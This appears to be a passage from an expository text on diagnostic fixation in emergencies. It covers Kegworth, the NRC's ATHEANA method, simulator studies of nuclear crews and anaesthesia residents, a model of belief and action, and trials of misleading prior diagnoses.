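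The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch concluded that this persuaded the pilots that they had identified the faulty engine. They had throttled back the healthy one. They had first disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and the damaged left engine had then settled at a lower power. The pilots then shut down the right engine. The left engine kept running during the descent but failed when they needed more power on the approach to East Midlands Airport. The aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

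The pilots had opportunities to revise their diagnosis. The vibration gauge for the left engine was reading high, and during the descent the captain began to go back over the symptoms, but a radio message interrupted him. People in the cabin, including some of the crew, had seen flames coming from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots, who would otherwise have had another chance to reconsider.

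The error persisted because the pilots seemed to have tested their diagnosis and confirmed it. When a symptom stops after an action, that is good evidence for the diagnosis only if the symptom would have continued had the diagnosis been wrong. An operator can sometimes check this by briefly reversing the action to see whether the symptom returns. Where that is unsafe, she can at least look at the instruments for the other engine, pump or sensor before she does anything she cannot undo.

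### An invented example of how long a garden path lasts

Simple arithmetic shows how these conditions combine. An operator faces two possible faults, which she considers equally likely. The first cue favours the wrong one by 16 to 1. After that, a new cue arrives every 30 seconds and favours the right one by 2 to 1. Each of these cues doubles the odds of the right answer, so after *n* of them

odds of the right answer = 2ⁿ ÷ 16.

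After four later cues the odds are even. The right answer takes the lead at the fifth, after 2.5 minutes.

Now suppose she gives each later cue only half its proper weight, so that two cues count as much as one should. (Mathematically, she halves the log odds that each cue contributes.) She then needs nine cues before the right answer leads. If she instead weighs the cues properly but something masks the first cue in every pair, she still needs to see only five, but they now arrive a minute apart. The table also shows when she would reach odds of 16 to 1 for the right answer, in case she wants that much confidence before she acts.

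| Condition | Cues she must see before the right answer leads | Time until it leads | Time until it leads by 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees every cue and weighs it properly | 5 | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| She gives later cues half weight | 9 | 4.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Every second cue is masked | 5 | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Both | 9 | 9 minutes | 16 minutes |

In the top row, the operator favours the wrong answer for two minutes without making any error of reasoning. A period of wrong belief therefore does not prove fixation, and an assessor has to ask how long a careful person would have taken with the same cues. The delays in the next two rows are almost the same, but one comes from a fault in the operator and the other from a fault in the display, so an assessor could not tell from the times alone which to correct.

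Some kinds of masking are worse than the table suggests. If false reassurance replaces the masked cues, such as a light that favours the wrong answer by 2 to 1, each false cue cancels a true one and the right answer never becomes the more likely one. An action that seems to work, as at Kegworth, might add one cue that favours the wrong answer by 8 to 1. That would cancel three later true cues and delay the careful operator by another minute and a half.

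The example assumes that the cues are independent. Ten readings from one thermometer do not count as ten cues, because anything that made the first reading wrong would probably affect the others too. Operators also don't calculate odds, and nobody could supply such exact figures for a real control room. The figures are useful for comparing conditions, not for predicting how long a crew will take.

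### How ATHEANA searches for misleading conditions

ATHEANA is a more systematic way to look for such conditions before an accident. The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis*, published in May 2000, has a team of analysts start with the expected course of an emergency and look for variations that would lead a crew into an unsafe act. The analysts are looking for an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and human factors, such as training and communications, that makes a particular unsafe act likely.

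The analysts begin by defining the question and scope of the study. Then they describe the base case, which is how the emergency would normally unfold, and define the relevant unsafe acts. For the water-cooled reactor in the earlier examples, the base case might be a pump failure in which the flow drops, the temperature rises and the standby pump restores the flow. The unsafe act might be to keep working with the pumps when the fault is elsewhere.

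Next, the analysts look for weak points in what the operators know and expect. They consider how the operators expect events to unfold, how much time each phase allows, what they tend to do, and which formal and informal rules they follow. At the reactor, the analysts would learn that the pump had problems last month and that everyone now suspects it first.

The central step is a search for deviations from the base case, which has four parts. The analysts look for

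- changes in how the event starts or develops, such as a flow that falls slowly instead of suddenly
- situations in which the operators' rules would mislead them, such as a procedure that tells them to change pumps whenever the flow is low
- dependencies on shared support systems, such as one power supply that serves both a valve and its indicator
- situations in which the operators' usual responses would be wrong.

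(The reactor examples are illustrations and do not come from the guidelines.) The guidelines' own worked examples of such deviations include a small leak that grows and a leak from the steam space of the pressurizer, the kind that misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

The analysts then add complicating factors to the deviations they have found. At this step the NRC lists many of the features that can mislead a crew, including failed, unavailable or wrongly configured equipment and faults in the way information reaches the operators. The list also includes instruments that calculate a reading from physical assumptions. A gauge that works out the water level from pressure, for instance, may be wrong if the water has begun to boil and its density has changed. Some plant behaviour is confusing even when every instrument is accurate, as the rising pressurizer level was at Three Mile Island. Finally,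 the analysts ask whether the crew could still recover, and they estimate how probable the failure is.

The NRC's 2007 *ATHEANA User's Guide* separates the misleading features of a whole scenario from those of individual readings. For both, assessors using the guide consider whether the feature would make a situation harder to detect, understand or respond to. The division is useful to them because the order in which readings change can create a garden path even when every reading is accurate.

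### The objections to ATHEANA

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, reviewed the guidelines in December 1999, shortly before they appeared. In its letter, *NUREG-1624, Revision 1* (1999), the committee welcomed the shift from blaming "human error" to studying the context in which operators act. It thought the descriptive part of the method was achieving its purpose, but it was much less satisfied with the method's cost and the numbers it produced.

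The search requires human-reliability specialists, plant operators, risk analysts and possibly others. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards feared that so much work would discourage people from trying the method, and it wanted a quick screening process to show which human actions needed full analysis. It was also unconvinced by an example involving a fire, because the analysis did not explicitly identify the error-forcing contexts on which the method is supposed to rest. The committee did not see enough benefit over simpler methods to justify the effort.

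The committee objected that ATHEANA took its probabilities from HEART, an older method for estimating human error, without adapting it. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick, but it is far harder to estimate the chance that a crew's training or communications will be poor in the relevant way on the day it does. The committee asked the NRC to show that such estimates were possible.

The draft defined an error-forcing context as one in which error is likely, but elsewhere it allowed that such a context might not make an unsafe act more likely, so the committee recommended a different term. The committee also found that the draft did not formally address how operators make decisions or how time affects those decisions, although it expected operators to decide differently in an event lasting less than about 30 minutes than in a longer one. That omission matters for fixation, which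 develops over time. The committee also wanted the analysts to consider safety culture, because operators sometimes have to weigh safety against the cost of stopping the plant.

The NRC dealt with some of these objections, though slowly. The May 2000 edition still used the HEART tables. The 2007 guide describes the method more simply, adds a section on screening for when to use it, and changes how probabilities are estimated. A group of experts, in one room if possible, hears a full description of the context and discusses the evidence. Each expert then gives an estimate with a range, and the group produces a joint one. The guide keeps the term "error-forcing context" but defines it as a situation in which unsafe acts are "more likely", a weaker claim than the original "likely".

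The new procedure makes the estimates easier to examine because the experts have to give their reasons, but it does not show that the estimates are right. Experts who know the plant well may share the crew's assumptions and so underrate the scenarios most likely to deceive the crew. For a supervisory post, the list of deviations is probably more useful than their probabilities, because each deviation is a scenario that an assessor can give to real operators. The 2000 guidelines already had analysts prepare for simulator exercises before they began the search.

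## Testing nuclear crews on emergencies that hide their cause

Assessors who have found a misleading scenario can run it in a simulator to see whether real operators recover. They know the true fault because they chose it, and they can decide beforehand which cues will count as opportunities for operators to revise their diagnosis. An accident investigator has to decide this afterwards, when hindsight can bias the choice.

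### How to build a test of revision

Nuclear researchers have often tested crews on the rupture of a steam generator tube. When a tube breaks, radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the clean water that makes the steam, and radiation alarms on the steam side point almost directly to the fault. If the researchers remove these alarms, the crew at first sees only falling pressure and level in the reactor's water circuit, which several faults could cause. The remaining cue is the water level in the damaged steam generator, which rises more than it should. The rise takes some minutes to stand out because the crew is also pumping water into the steam generators.

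The researchers then need to measure when the crew changes its diagnosis. They can record when someone first names the true fault, when the crew opens the procedure for it and when the crew acts on it. These moments may be minutes apart. An action alone is poor evidence of a new diagnosis, since the Three Mile Island crew may have closed the block valve without revising theirs. Recordings of speech will miss the change if an operator changes his mind without saying so.

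The same crews should also face a plain version of the fault. If a crew takes 15 minutes to deal with the plain version and 25 with the misleading one, about 15 of those 25 minutes were probably spent on ordinary checking and acting, and only the other ten need explaining.

Researchers control the timing of the cues only roughly, because the simulated plant responds to what the crew does. An alarm that comes 30 seconds before the reactor shuts down is easier to notice than one that comes 10 seconds before, because the crew has more time to see it before dozens of others appear.

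### Six crews without a radiation alarm

*The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance* (Woods, Pople and Roth, 1990) describes an early test of this kind, which Woods, Wise and Hanes had reported in 1982. Six experienced crews faced a brief loss of power followed by a tube rupture. The power loss kept the radiation alarms from sounding. The crews took between 4.5 and 20 minutes to diagnose the rupture, compared with about a minute for a tube rupture on its own.

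Most of those times make the crews look faster than they were, because timing started only when the crew realised that this was not an ordinary shutdown. Five of the six crews took 5 to 11 minutes to realise it. The other crew kept treating the shutdown as ordinary for 20 minutes, which looks like an "everything is O.K." fixation.

Five crews suspected a tube rupture when they noticed the odd water level in one steam generator. By the time they diagnosed it, that level was between 10 and 42 percentage points above the others on the gauge, so some of them had overlooked a large difference. The remaining crew suspected a rupture about a minute after recognising that the shutdown was abnormal, and stopped feedwater to all the steam generators. If a level kept rising with no feedwater going in, the water had to be coming from somewhere else. They found the damaged steam generator when its level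 differed from the others by only 7 points.

Three pairs of control room instructors later tried a harder version, with a small additional leak that could explain some of the symptoms. The pairs recognised the abnormal level 13, 17 and 18 minutes after the shutdown. As instructors, they are unlikely to have lacked the basic knowledge. Their times cannot be used to measure how much the extra leak slowed them, because timing started at a different point than in the earlier version.

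### Procedures that do not wait for a diagnosis

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators generally had to diagnose an emergency before they could choose a procedure. If they misdiagnosed it, they could follow the procedure perfectly and still make matters worse. After Three Mile Island, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms without first identifying the cause.

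At plants that follow the Westinghouse guidelines, for example, the crew opens the same procedure whenever the reactor shuts down in an emergency. One operator reads out the steps, each with a reading to check and an action to take. Depending on the reading, the crew continues or moves to another procedure. Meanwhile, a technical adviser monitors a few critical safety functions, such as the removal of heat from the reactor. If one is in danger, the crew turns to a procedure for restoring it, whatever caused the trouble.

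This protects a crew from its own first guess, but it still depends on diagnosis. Someone had to decide in advance which readings should lead to which procedure, and those decisions can fail if a reading is missing or has an unusual cause.

### Where following the procedure was not enough

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested whether crews could manage by following the new procedures alone. Up to 11 crews at each of two American plants faced two kinds of simulated emergency, for a total of 38 runs. The researchers filmed the crews and looked for anything they did that was not in the current step of the procedure.

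In one emergency, the early signs suggested the wrong cause. Water from the reactor leaked into the residual heat removal system, a connected cooling system built for much lower pressure. A relief valve in that system released the water into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The resulting radiation looked like that from an ordinary leak inside the building, so the procedures directed the crews to the instructions for that kind of leak. Meanwhile, the pressure was building towards a second break in the low-pressure system.

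There was a procedure for this kind of leak, but the crews could not easily reach it. At the first plant, no step led to it from the procedure they were in. At the second, a step led to it if there was radiation in the neighbouring auxiliary building, and the researchers timed the scenario so that this radiation would appear only after the crew had passed the step. (The timing slipped for one of the nine crews they analysed, who reached the procedure as its writers had intended.)

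Crews at the first plant eventually reached a step that said only to identify and isolate the leak. Eight of the 11 ended with one plausible explanation for all the symptoms, and another had only a vague idea of the problem. The other two concluded that there were two separate leaks. A preference for a single explanation would have helped these two crews, neither of which mentioned the burst tank that linked the symptoms inside the building to those outside.

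An alarm for high pressure in the heat removal system had sounded just before the shutdown. Five crews noticed it, and four of them identified the problem in that system early. Of the six crews who missed it, four recognised the problem only after an instructor, playing a colleague elsewhere in the plant, phoned in a report that pointed to it. By then the pipe had burst, and in a real plant it would have been too late to isolate the leak.

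One crew that missed the alarm and got no telephone call shows how operators can recover from a wrong first idea. They knew that water was reaching the tank, but they dismissed the heat removal system as the source because its isolation valves should have been shut and without power. They suspected the seals of the reactor coolant pumps instead. They discussed whether closing off the flow from the seals could cause any harm, then closed it off and watched the reactor pressure. It kept falling, so they dropped the idea and went back to a printed list of the alarms, where they found the one they had missed, about 40 minutes after the shutdown. Their test was useful because they knew what effect to look for if they were right and took its absence seriously.

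Five crews at the first plant began with a fairly implausible explanation, and three later replaced it with a better one. Each time, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had suggested the first. Roth and colleagues link this to an argument by the psychologist James Reason and others that a newcomer is more likely to correct a wrong assessment than the person who made it. Three cases are only weak support, and those who offered the better explanations were colleagues who had been in the room all along.

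At the second plant the researchers suppressed the alarm. Even so, five of the nine crews soon realised that this was not an ordinary leak, because the humidity and pressure in the containment building were lower than they expected given how fast the plant was losing water. An operator can use such a cue only if she knows roughly how large the symptoms should be.

Following the steps could also trap a crew in a loop. One crew stopped some pumps as instructed, and the pressure fell, which returned them to an earlier procedure. There they restarted the pumps, the pressure rose, and they were back where they had begun. Their technical adviser saw that this could continue indefinitely and suggested leaving the pumps off so that the crew could get past the step that kept sending them back. An expert on the procedures later preferred a different solution, but it also departed from the literal wording.

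### Telling a fault from the crew's own actions

In an emergency, operators' own actions constantly change the readings they rely on. In the leak scenario, one step required the crew to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". A falling pressure could mean a broken steam line, but the crews were cooling the plant, which lowers the pressure too. Twelve crews across the two plants reached the step with the pressure falling, and nine decided to treat it as stable.

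One of these crews did this by talking through what they knew was pulling the pressure down. They were feeding three steam generators at the maximum rate, and emergency injection was cooling the reactor. They judged this enough to explain the fall and noted no other sign of a broken steam line. Then the operator reading the procedure asked the others whether they agreed.

The reasoning was right here, but the crew at Three Mile Island reasoned the same way when they mistakenly attributed the hot discharge line to leftover heat. Such reasoning is safe only if the crew compares the size of the effect with the size of the known cause, and repeats the comparison as time passes.

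The other emergency made that comparison harder. The steam generators lost their feedwater, so the reactor was losing its normal cooling. While trying to restore the feedwater, the crew had to open a relief valve on the pressurizer and close it again. The valve kept leaking, although its indicator showed it as closed, and the procedures contained no guidance on finding the leak. At first, the cooling the crew had started could explain the falling level and pressure. Later, steam collected in the reactor vessel while the pressurizer filled with water, which the cooling could not explain.

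Most crews found the leak. But in one version of the scenario, two crews initially attributed the leak's symptoms to the cooling and decided against starting emergency injection. In the other version, the only guidance on injection was a caution that the crew might have to start it by hand if conditions got worse. Most crews did not realise the decision to start it was theirs, and the majority let the plant deteriorate until it reached a limit for which they had explicit instructions.

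A crew's own action could create a false cue. At the second plant, where the leak spread into another cooling system, a procedure required crews to switch part of that system from one set of pipes to the other. This moved the contamination into the second set and triggered alarms there. Some crews wrongly concluded that the part they had switched was the source of the leak. One of these crews had previously suspected a component in the heat removal system, which was closer to the truth, so its new diagnosis was less accurate than its earlier one.

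The crews differed a good deal, even with the same training and procedures. In every scenario, at least one crew, about a tenth of those taking part, had trouble finding the source of the problem and responding to it. In one crew, the shift supervisor saw that the tank had burst but never told the operator directing the response. The crew found the problem in the heat removal system late, and only by chance, when an operator stopped a pump and a pressure reading did not fall as he expected.

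### The same crews with and without the radiation signs

A later experiment at Halden in Norway compared a plain tube rupture with a masked one. Fourteen crews of three licensed operators faced both versions in late 2006, in varying order and mixed with other emergencies. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) uses the results to check the predictions of several human reliability analysis methods, including ATHEANA.

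In the plain version, the radiation alarms sounded almost at once. In the masked version, a large steam line break nearly coincided with the tube rupture. The steam lines closed automatically, as they should, and the researchers disabled the remaining radiation signs on the steam side.

| | Plain version | Masked version |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the start of the leak until the crew isolated the steam generator | 10 to 21 minutes, median 15 | 20 to 45 minutes, median about 26 |
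| Crews over the time limit | 1 of 14 (limit 20 minutes) | 7 of 14 (limit 25 minutes) |
| Average time from opening the first emergency procedure to opening the one for a tube rupture | 7 minutes | Almost 21 minutes |
| Average time for the isolation itself | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Crews over the limit were slower than their trainers would expect, but they had not necessarily damaged the plant. The last two rows show that once crews had opened the right procedure, they worked almost as fast as before, so nearly all of the delay came from working out what was wrong.

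In the plain version, every crew entered the tube-rupture procedure from the same step, a check for radiation. In the masked version, most crews found no radiation at that step, although Lois and colleagues list radiation as the reason two crews eventually opened the procedure. With the steam lines closed, radiation could not reach the detectors on them. Most of the crews, and perhaps all, did not take this into account and treated the absence of radiation as evidence against a rupture. The crews at Roth and colleagues' second plant had reasoned correctly from a missing symptom, because their instruments would have shown it if it had been there.

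Most crews eventually relied on the rising level in the damaged steam generator, as the crews in 1982 had done. Nine of the 14 opened the tube-rupture procedure without an instruction to do so. According to Lois and colleagues, the level was clearly diverging by the time the crews reached a step that typically came 11 or 12 minutes after they opened the first procedure. On average, then, they took another nine or ten minutes to act on the cue. They spent some of that time on reasonable checks, and one crew held a long discussion because nobody could explain a rising level without radiation.

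Another crew came closer to a fixation. Someone mentioned a tube rupture, but the crew did not act on it. They tried to isolate the steam lines, which had already closed. Soon afterwards, a colleague reported that steam in the turbine building was clearing, and the crew concluded that they had dealt with a broken steam line. A steam line had in fact broken, so the diagnosis was correct but incomplete, and the clearing steam seemed to confirm it. When the supervisor finally ordered the crew to switch to the tube-rupture procedure, the reactor operator hesitated because there was still no sign of radiation.

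The masked version lacked the radiation signs and also added the broken steam line, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. A version with the steam line break and working radiation alarms would have isolated the effect of the missing signs.

### How much to conclude from so few crews

Fourteen crews are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If 7 out of 14 miss a limit, the true rate among similar crews could plausibly be from 23 to 77 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). But all 14 crews took longer in the masked version, which would be very unlikely if the two versions were equally hard. Tests of this size can therefore show that a scenario delays people, and recordings can show where they get stuck, but neither can show how often this would happen in service.

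Tests on the plain version are also a poor way to rank crews. The only crew to miss the limit in the plain version met it in the masked one. The slowest crew in the masked version took 45 minutes, but it had needed a little over 14 in the plain one, slightly better than the median. Testing only on the plain version would have given no reason to worry about that crew.

The Halden operators practised plain tube ruptures in a simulator twice a year, so the difference between the versions may partly reflect how well they knew the plain one. They also worked at computer screens instead of their usual panels. Some had trouble isolating the steam generator because the simulated plant differed from their own and a procedure step was complicated.

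The crews also knew that something was about to go wrong. Roth and colleagues told theirs that the research concerned challenging emergencies. Operators have much less reason to discount an odd reading in a simulator than on an ordinary shift, so these tests probably underestimate how often the "everything is O.K." fixation occurs. Assessors could reduce the problem by including uneventful sessions and false alarms, although crews would still know they were in a simulator.

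## Testing anaesthetists in a simulated crisis

The nuclear crews worked in teams, followed written procedures and usually had tens of minutes to find the fault. An anaesthetist whose patient is running short of oxygen has only a few minutes, and may have to work out the cause alone. Researchers can put dozens of anaesthetists through the same simulated emergency one at a time, so they can study more people than the nuclear tests did and observe more closely how each one reasons.

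### Thirty-nine residents and a blocked breathing tube

Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, watched 39 anaesthesia residents, doctors training in the specialty, handle such an emergency in a simulated operating theatre. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) describes them as advanced residents from several teaching hospitals doing compulsory simulator training.

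Each resident took over the care of a computer-controlled mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Soon it became difficult to push air into her lungs, and the monitor showed her blood oxygen falling. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each have caused this, but some of the evidence contradicted each explanation. The true cause was a plug of mucus in the breathing tube, a common problem that anaesthetists learn about in training. The plug let some air through, but not enough to keep her alive. Treating any of the other conditions brought no lasting improvement, so each failed treatment gave the resident a chance to revise the diagnosis.

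Rudolph recorded what the residents said about their diagnoses, treatments and tests as they worked, and reviewed the video with them afterwards. She then sorted the residents into four modes of problem solving. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008) give the results in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*.

| Mode | Residents | Resolved the problem | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis (average) | Diagnoses considered (average) | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis (average) |
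|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The two stalled residents could hardly form a diagnosis, so they did very little. The fixated residents quickly settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis. They briefly considered one or two others but kept coming back to their favourite, and most repeated a single treatment over and over. The vagabonding residents had plenty of ideas but tested none thoroughly. Rudolph took the concept of vagabonding from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who had seen something similar in public officials choosing between policies.

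The adaptive residents worked through the treatment for one diagnosis step by step, and moved to another diagnosis when the treatment did not work. Morrison and colleagues report that all nine made the correct diagnosis, so two of them apparently identified the plug but failed to clear the airway.

### Having ideas without testing them

More residents vagabonded (17) than fixated (11), and none in either group saved the patient. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not establish that vagabonding is generally the more common failure. The result does show that an assessor who looks only for fixation could miss more than half of those who fail.

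The successful residents considered about five diagnoses each, one fewer than the vagabonding residents. They differed more in how they acted on each diagnosis, taking more than twice as many treatment steps. Earlier writers had usually recommended that people at risk of fixation consider more alternatives. That might have helped some of the 11 fixated residents, but the 17 vagabonding residents already had more alternatives than they could use.

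An assessor can tell vagabonding from the "everything but that" form of fixation by recording whether the person ever named the true fault and, if so, what they did to test it. Someone who never thought of the fault needs help thinking of it, while someone who named it but moved on after 20 seconds needs a reason to stay with it longer.

The numbers of steps and diagnoses are weaker evidence than they look. Rudolph sorted the residents by what they said and did, so we would expect the groups to differ on measures of the same behaviour. Success could also have increased the number of steps. A resident who suspected the plug early would have found encouraging signs and kept going, while one who suspected asthma had less reason to continue. Rudolph set out to test a technique for reducing fixation and developed the four modes in a later analysis, after revising her theory, so the modes need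 testing on a new group of doctors.

Rudolph concluded that the residents' failures came from limits in reflection and communication rather than in technical knowledge. This fits the choice of such a familiar problem. The failures also resemble the inert knowledge of the people who could describe a child's heart disease but never thought of it.

### A model of belief and action

Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the same process can produce fixation, vagabonding or success. The simulated doctor always has a leading diagnosis and one alternative. As she works through the treatment for the leading diagnosis, she uncovers cues about whether it is right. She updates her belief using these cues, but gives them less weight the more firmly she believes the diagnosis. Meanwhile, the alternative becomes more plausible because the patient has not improved. If it becomes more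 plausible than the leading diagnosis, it takes its place. She then starts again at the first treatment step, with a new alternative whose plausibility starts at zero.

Apart from the times, which are in minutes, the main quantities in the model run from 0 to 1. *S* is the share of the treatment steps she has completed:

rate of increase in *S* = (1 − *S*) ÷ 8.

At this pace she completes about 63 per cent of the steps in eight minutes. The cues, *C*, start at the level of her initial belief, *P₀*, and move towards the truth as she does more:

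*C* = *P₀* + *S* × (*T* − *P₀*),

where *T* is 1 if the leading diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight she gives the cues depends on her current belief, *P*:

*W* = (1 − *P*)ᵏ.

The exponent *k* is the strength of the effect of belief on interpretation. If *k* is 0, she always gives the cues full weight. The higher it is, the sooner belief makes her discount them. Her belief then moves towards a new level, *N*, which combines the cues with her own confidence:

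*N* = *C* × *W* + (1 − *W*)

rate of change in *P* = (*N* − *P*) ÷ 2.

The alternative, *A*, grows at its own rate:

rate of increase in *A* = *m* × (1 − *A*) ÷ 4,

where *m* is 1 or 2 − 2*P*, whichever is smaller. Once her belief in the leading diagnosis passes 0.5, it therefore slows the growth of any rival.

Suppose the leading diagnosis is wrong. The anaesthetist's belief in it began at 0.5 and is now 0.6, with half the steps completed. The cues have a value of 0.25, so they count against the diagnosis. The table shows how she interprets them at the values of *k* that Morrison and colleagues used.

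| *k* | Weight she gives the cues | Level her belief moves towards | Result of the full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 (up) | Fixation on the first diagnosis |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.53 (down) | Success |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 (down) | Vagabonding |

In the full simulations, the first three diagnoses were wrong and the fourth was right, which matches the most common order among Rudolph's residents. With *k* at 0.5, the simulated doctor drops the first diagnosis after about four minutes, rejects the second and third, then reaches the fourth and keeps it. With *k* at 1, she still holds the first diagnosis when the run ends at 25 minutes.

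With *k* at 0.15, she drops the first diagnosis in under three minutes, but she later drops the right one too. When she turns to the right diagnosis, she has little evidence for it because she has not yet taken any steps to treat it. Her belief in it grows slowly, and the next alternative comes to seem more plausible before the evidence arrives.

A little self-confirmation helps the anaesthetist because it keeps her on the right diagnosis long enough to test it. Being open to every cue doesn't help her while she still has very few. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, the 2009 journal version of this work, calls confirmation bias helpful as well as harmful.

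### How the pace of action matters

Morrison and colleagues then kept *k* at 0.15 and varied how long the steps took, from 1 to 16 minutes instead of the usual 8. The 11 runs fell into two distinct groups, faster ones in which the doctor kept the right diagnosis and slower ones in which she abandoned it. Near the boundary between the groups, a small change in pace decided the outcome. In further runs, the less her belief protected a diagnosis, the faster she had to act. If alternatives gained ground very quickly, a somewhat stronger belief helped little, and she still had to act very fast.

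These runs all concerned vagabonding, but the equations imply that taking steps faster also helps against fixation. With *k* at 1 and the usual pace, the alternative would take about 50 minutes to overtake a wrong first diagnosis, which is far too late for the patient. If each step took 1 minute instead of 8, it would take less than five minutes. However, speed helps only if the steps are new. Most of Rudolph's fixated residents repeated one treatment, which does not count as progress in the model.

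An assessor can use this without accepting the exact numbers, by asking how soon an operator can learn the result of a check. If a drug takes five minutes to work, an anaesthetist must wait that long to find out whether it has failed, and other explanations will occur to her in the meantime. Morrison and colleagues expect vagabonding where urgency and stakes are high, information is slow to arrive and many explanations are plausible, especially if the problem is new or the person inexperienced. They also warn that training people to avoid fixation may make them more likely to vagabond. Neither the model nor Rudolph's data tests that warning, but anyone who introduces such training should measure both fixation and vagabonding.

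### What the model takes for granted

The model owes its fixation to a questionable assumption. When *k* is 1, the rule for updating belief reduces to

rate of change in *P* = *C* × (1 − *P*) ÷ 2,

which can never be negative. Contrary evidence can slow the rise in belief but cannot reverse it. This is because the model treats whatever weight the doctor withholds from the cues as if it were full confirmation. If she simply ignored the cues, her belief ought to stay where it was. In the invented example of the garden path, an operator who gave the later cues half weight took about twice as long to reach the right answer, but she did reach it.

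The assumption has some support, because the fixated residents apparently read the results of their treatments as favouring their diagnosis. Under this assumption, the model describes people who misread contrary evidence, but would not fit someone who never looked at it.

The model makes other important simplifications. Alternative diagnoses become more plausible over time, whether or not any evidence favours them. Each diagnosis is wholly right or wholly wrong, and the right one comes fourth, though Morrison and colleagues report that their main results also held when the wrong ones were partly right and when the right one came earlier or later. The model also leaves out the patient's deterioration, so the danger does not grow as the doctor delays.

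Morrison and colleagues built the model from Rudolph's data and adjusted it to reproduce her modes, so the match shows that their explanation is coherent, but not that it is correct. They acknowledge that slower generation of new ideas could also produce fixation, and that there is too little data to choose between the many possible models. The data also don't justify treating *k* as a personality trait when selecting staff, because it stands for differences between people, between situations or both.

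### A wrong diagnosis from another doctor

Neither Rudolph's study nor the model can show what starts a fixation, because nobody varied what the residents believed at the start. A randomised trial can do this by giving some participants a false lead and comparing them with others who treat the same patient without it.

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, tested 156 fourth-year medical students in Basel and then 44 doctors in internal medicine and intensive care. Each participant assessed a simulated patient who was having a heart attack. The patient said his family doctor had sent him in urgently. He either gave no diagnosis or said the doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some of the students heard the correct diagnosis instead. Participants had four minutes, and those who heard the wrong diagnosis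 had a fifth minute to check it.

| Participants | Diagnosis they heard | Correct final diagnosis | Correct diagnosis, or ordered an electrocardiogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 48 of 52 (92%) | 51 of 52 (98%) |
| Students | Heart attack | 49 of 52 (94%) | 50 of 52 (96%) |
| Students | Pulmonary embolism | 14 of 52 (27%) | 28 of 52 (54%) |
| Doctors | None | 20 of 21 (95%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
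| Doctors | Pulmonary embolism | 15 of 23 (65%) | 21 of 23 (91%) |

Among those who heard the wrong diagnosis, 31 students and six doctors gave it as their own. The scoring was lenient, since anyone who mentioned a heart attack as a possibility counted as correct. The effect on the students is too large to be due to chance. The effect on the doctors is less certain, with a plausible range from under 10 percentage points to just over 50. Meyer and colleagues stopped that part of the trial early, at about half the planned number of participants, because the difference was already clear. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate the effect.

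The last column matters more for the patient because an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, would probably have revealed the heart attack. Nearly all the misled doctors either suspected one or ordered the test, so their routine gave them a way to discover the mistake. The misled students had much less protection against the mistake, and they also treated the patient according to the wrong diagnosis they had heard. Only four of the 52 gave nitroglycerin, a drug for heart pain, and 22 ordered a blood test for clots. Of the 52 students who had heard no diagnosis, 25 gave nitroglycerin and none ordered the clot test.

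Much of this was probably premature closure rather than fixation. The patient answered only the questions he was asked, so participants had to look for the contrary evidence. Participants who asked whether the pain spread were more likely to be right, as were students who asked what it felt like. The pain was pressing and spread to his left elbow and neck, as is typical of a heart attack. Students who had listed these symptoms in a questionnaire beforehand were no more likely to ask about them, which also looks like inert knowledge.

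The misled students also did little to check the diagnosis they had heard. They typically asked one question specific to an embolism, whether or not their final diagnosis was right. Despite the extra minute, they asked no more questions overall than the students who had heard no diagnosis.

### A misleading handover with no measurable effect

*The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency* (Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan, 2025) reports the trial of misleading handovers mentioned earlier. The simulated emergency was a mucus plug, as in Rudolph's study. The 34 participants were medical officers in Pietermaritzburg, South Africa, who had recently passed a diploma in anaesthesia. Half received a written handover note describing the patient as previously healthy. The other half read that she had poorly controlled asthma, which, like a mucus plug, can make the lungs hard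 to ventilate.

The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, which was the longest time possible. The simulation ended when the patient's heart stopped pumping, four minutes after her oxygen began to fall. At least half of each group therefore reached the diagnosis only at the last moment or not at all. The trial could not have detected whether the handover would have delayed some of them by another five minutes.

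Ferreira and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 15 seconds. With 17 people in each group, it could do so only if individual times had a standard deviation of about 15 seconds or less. Times in the misled group varied much more than that, with the middle half spanning 78 seconds.

Other results do not rule out an effect. Twelve of the 17 participants with the neutral handover considered the correct diagnosis at some point, compared with nine of the 17 with the misleading one. Given the small numbers, the true difference could be anything from 15 percentage points in favour of the misled group to 50 points against it. That range includes the 30-point effect that Meyer and colleagues found among doctors. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that people can recover from a biased start than its headline suggests.

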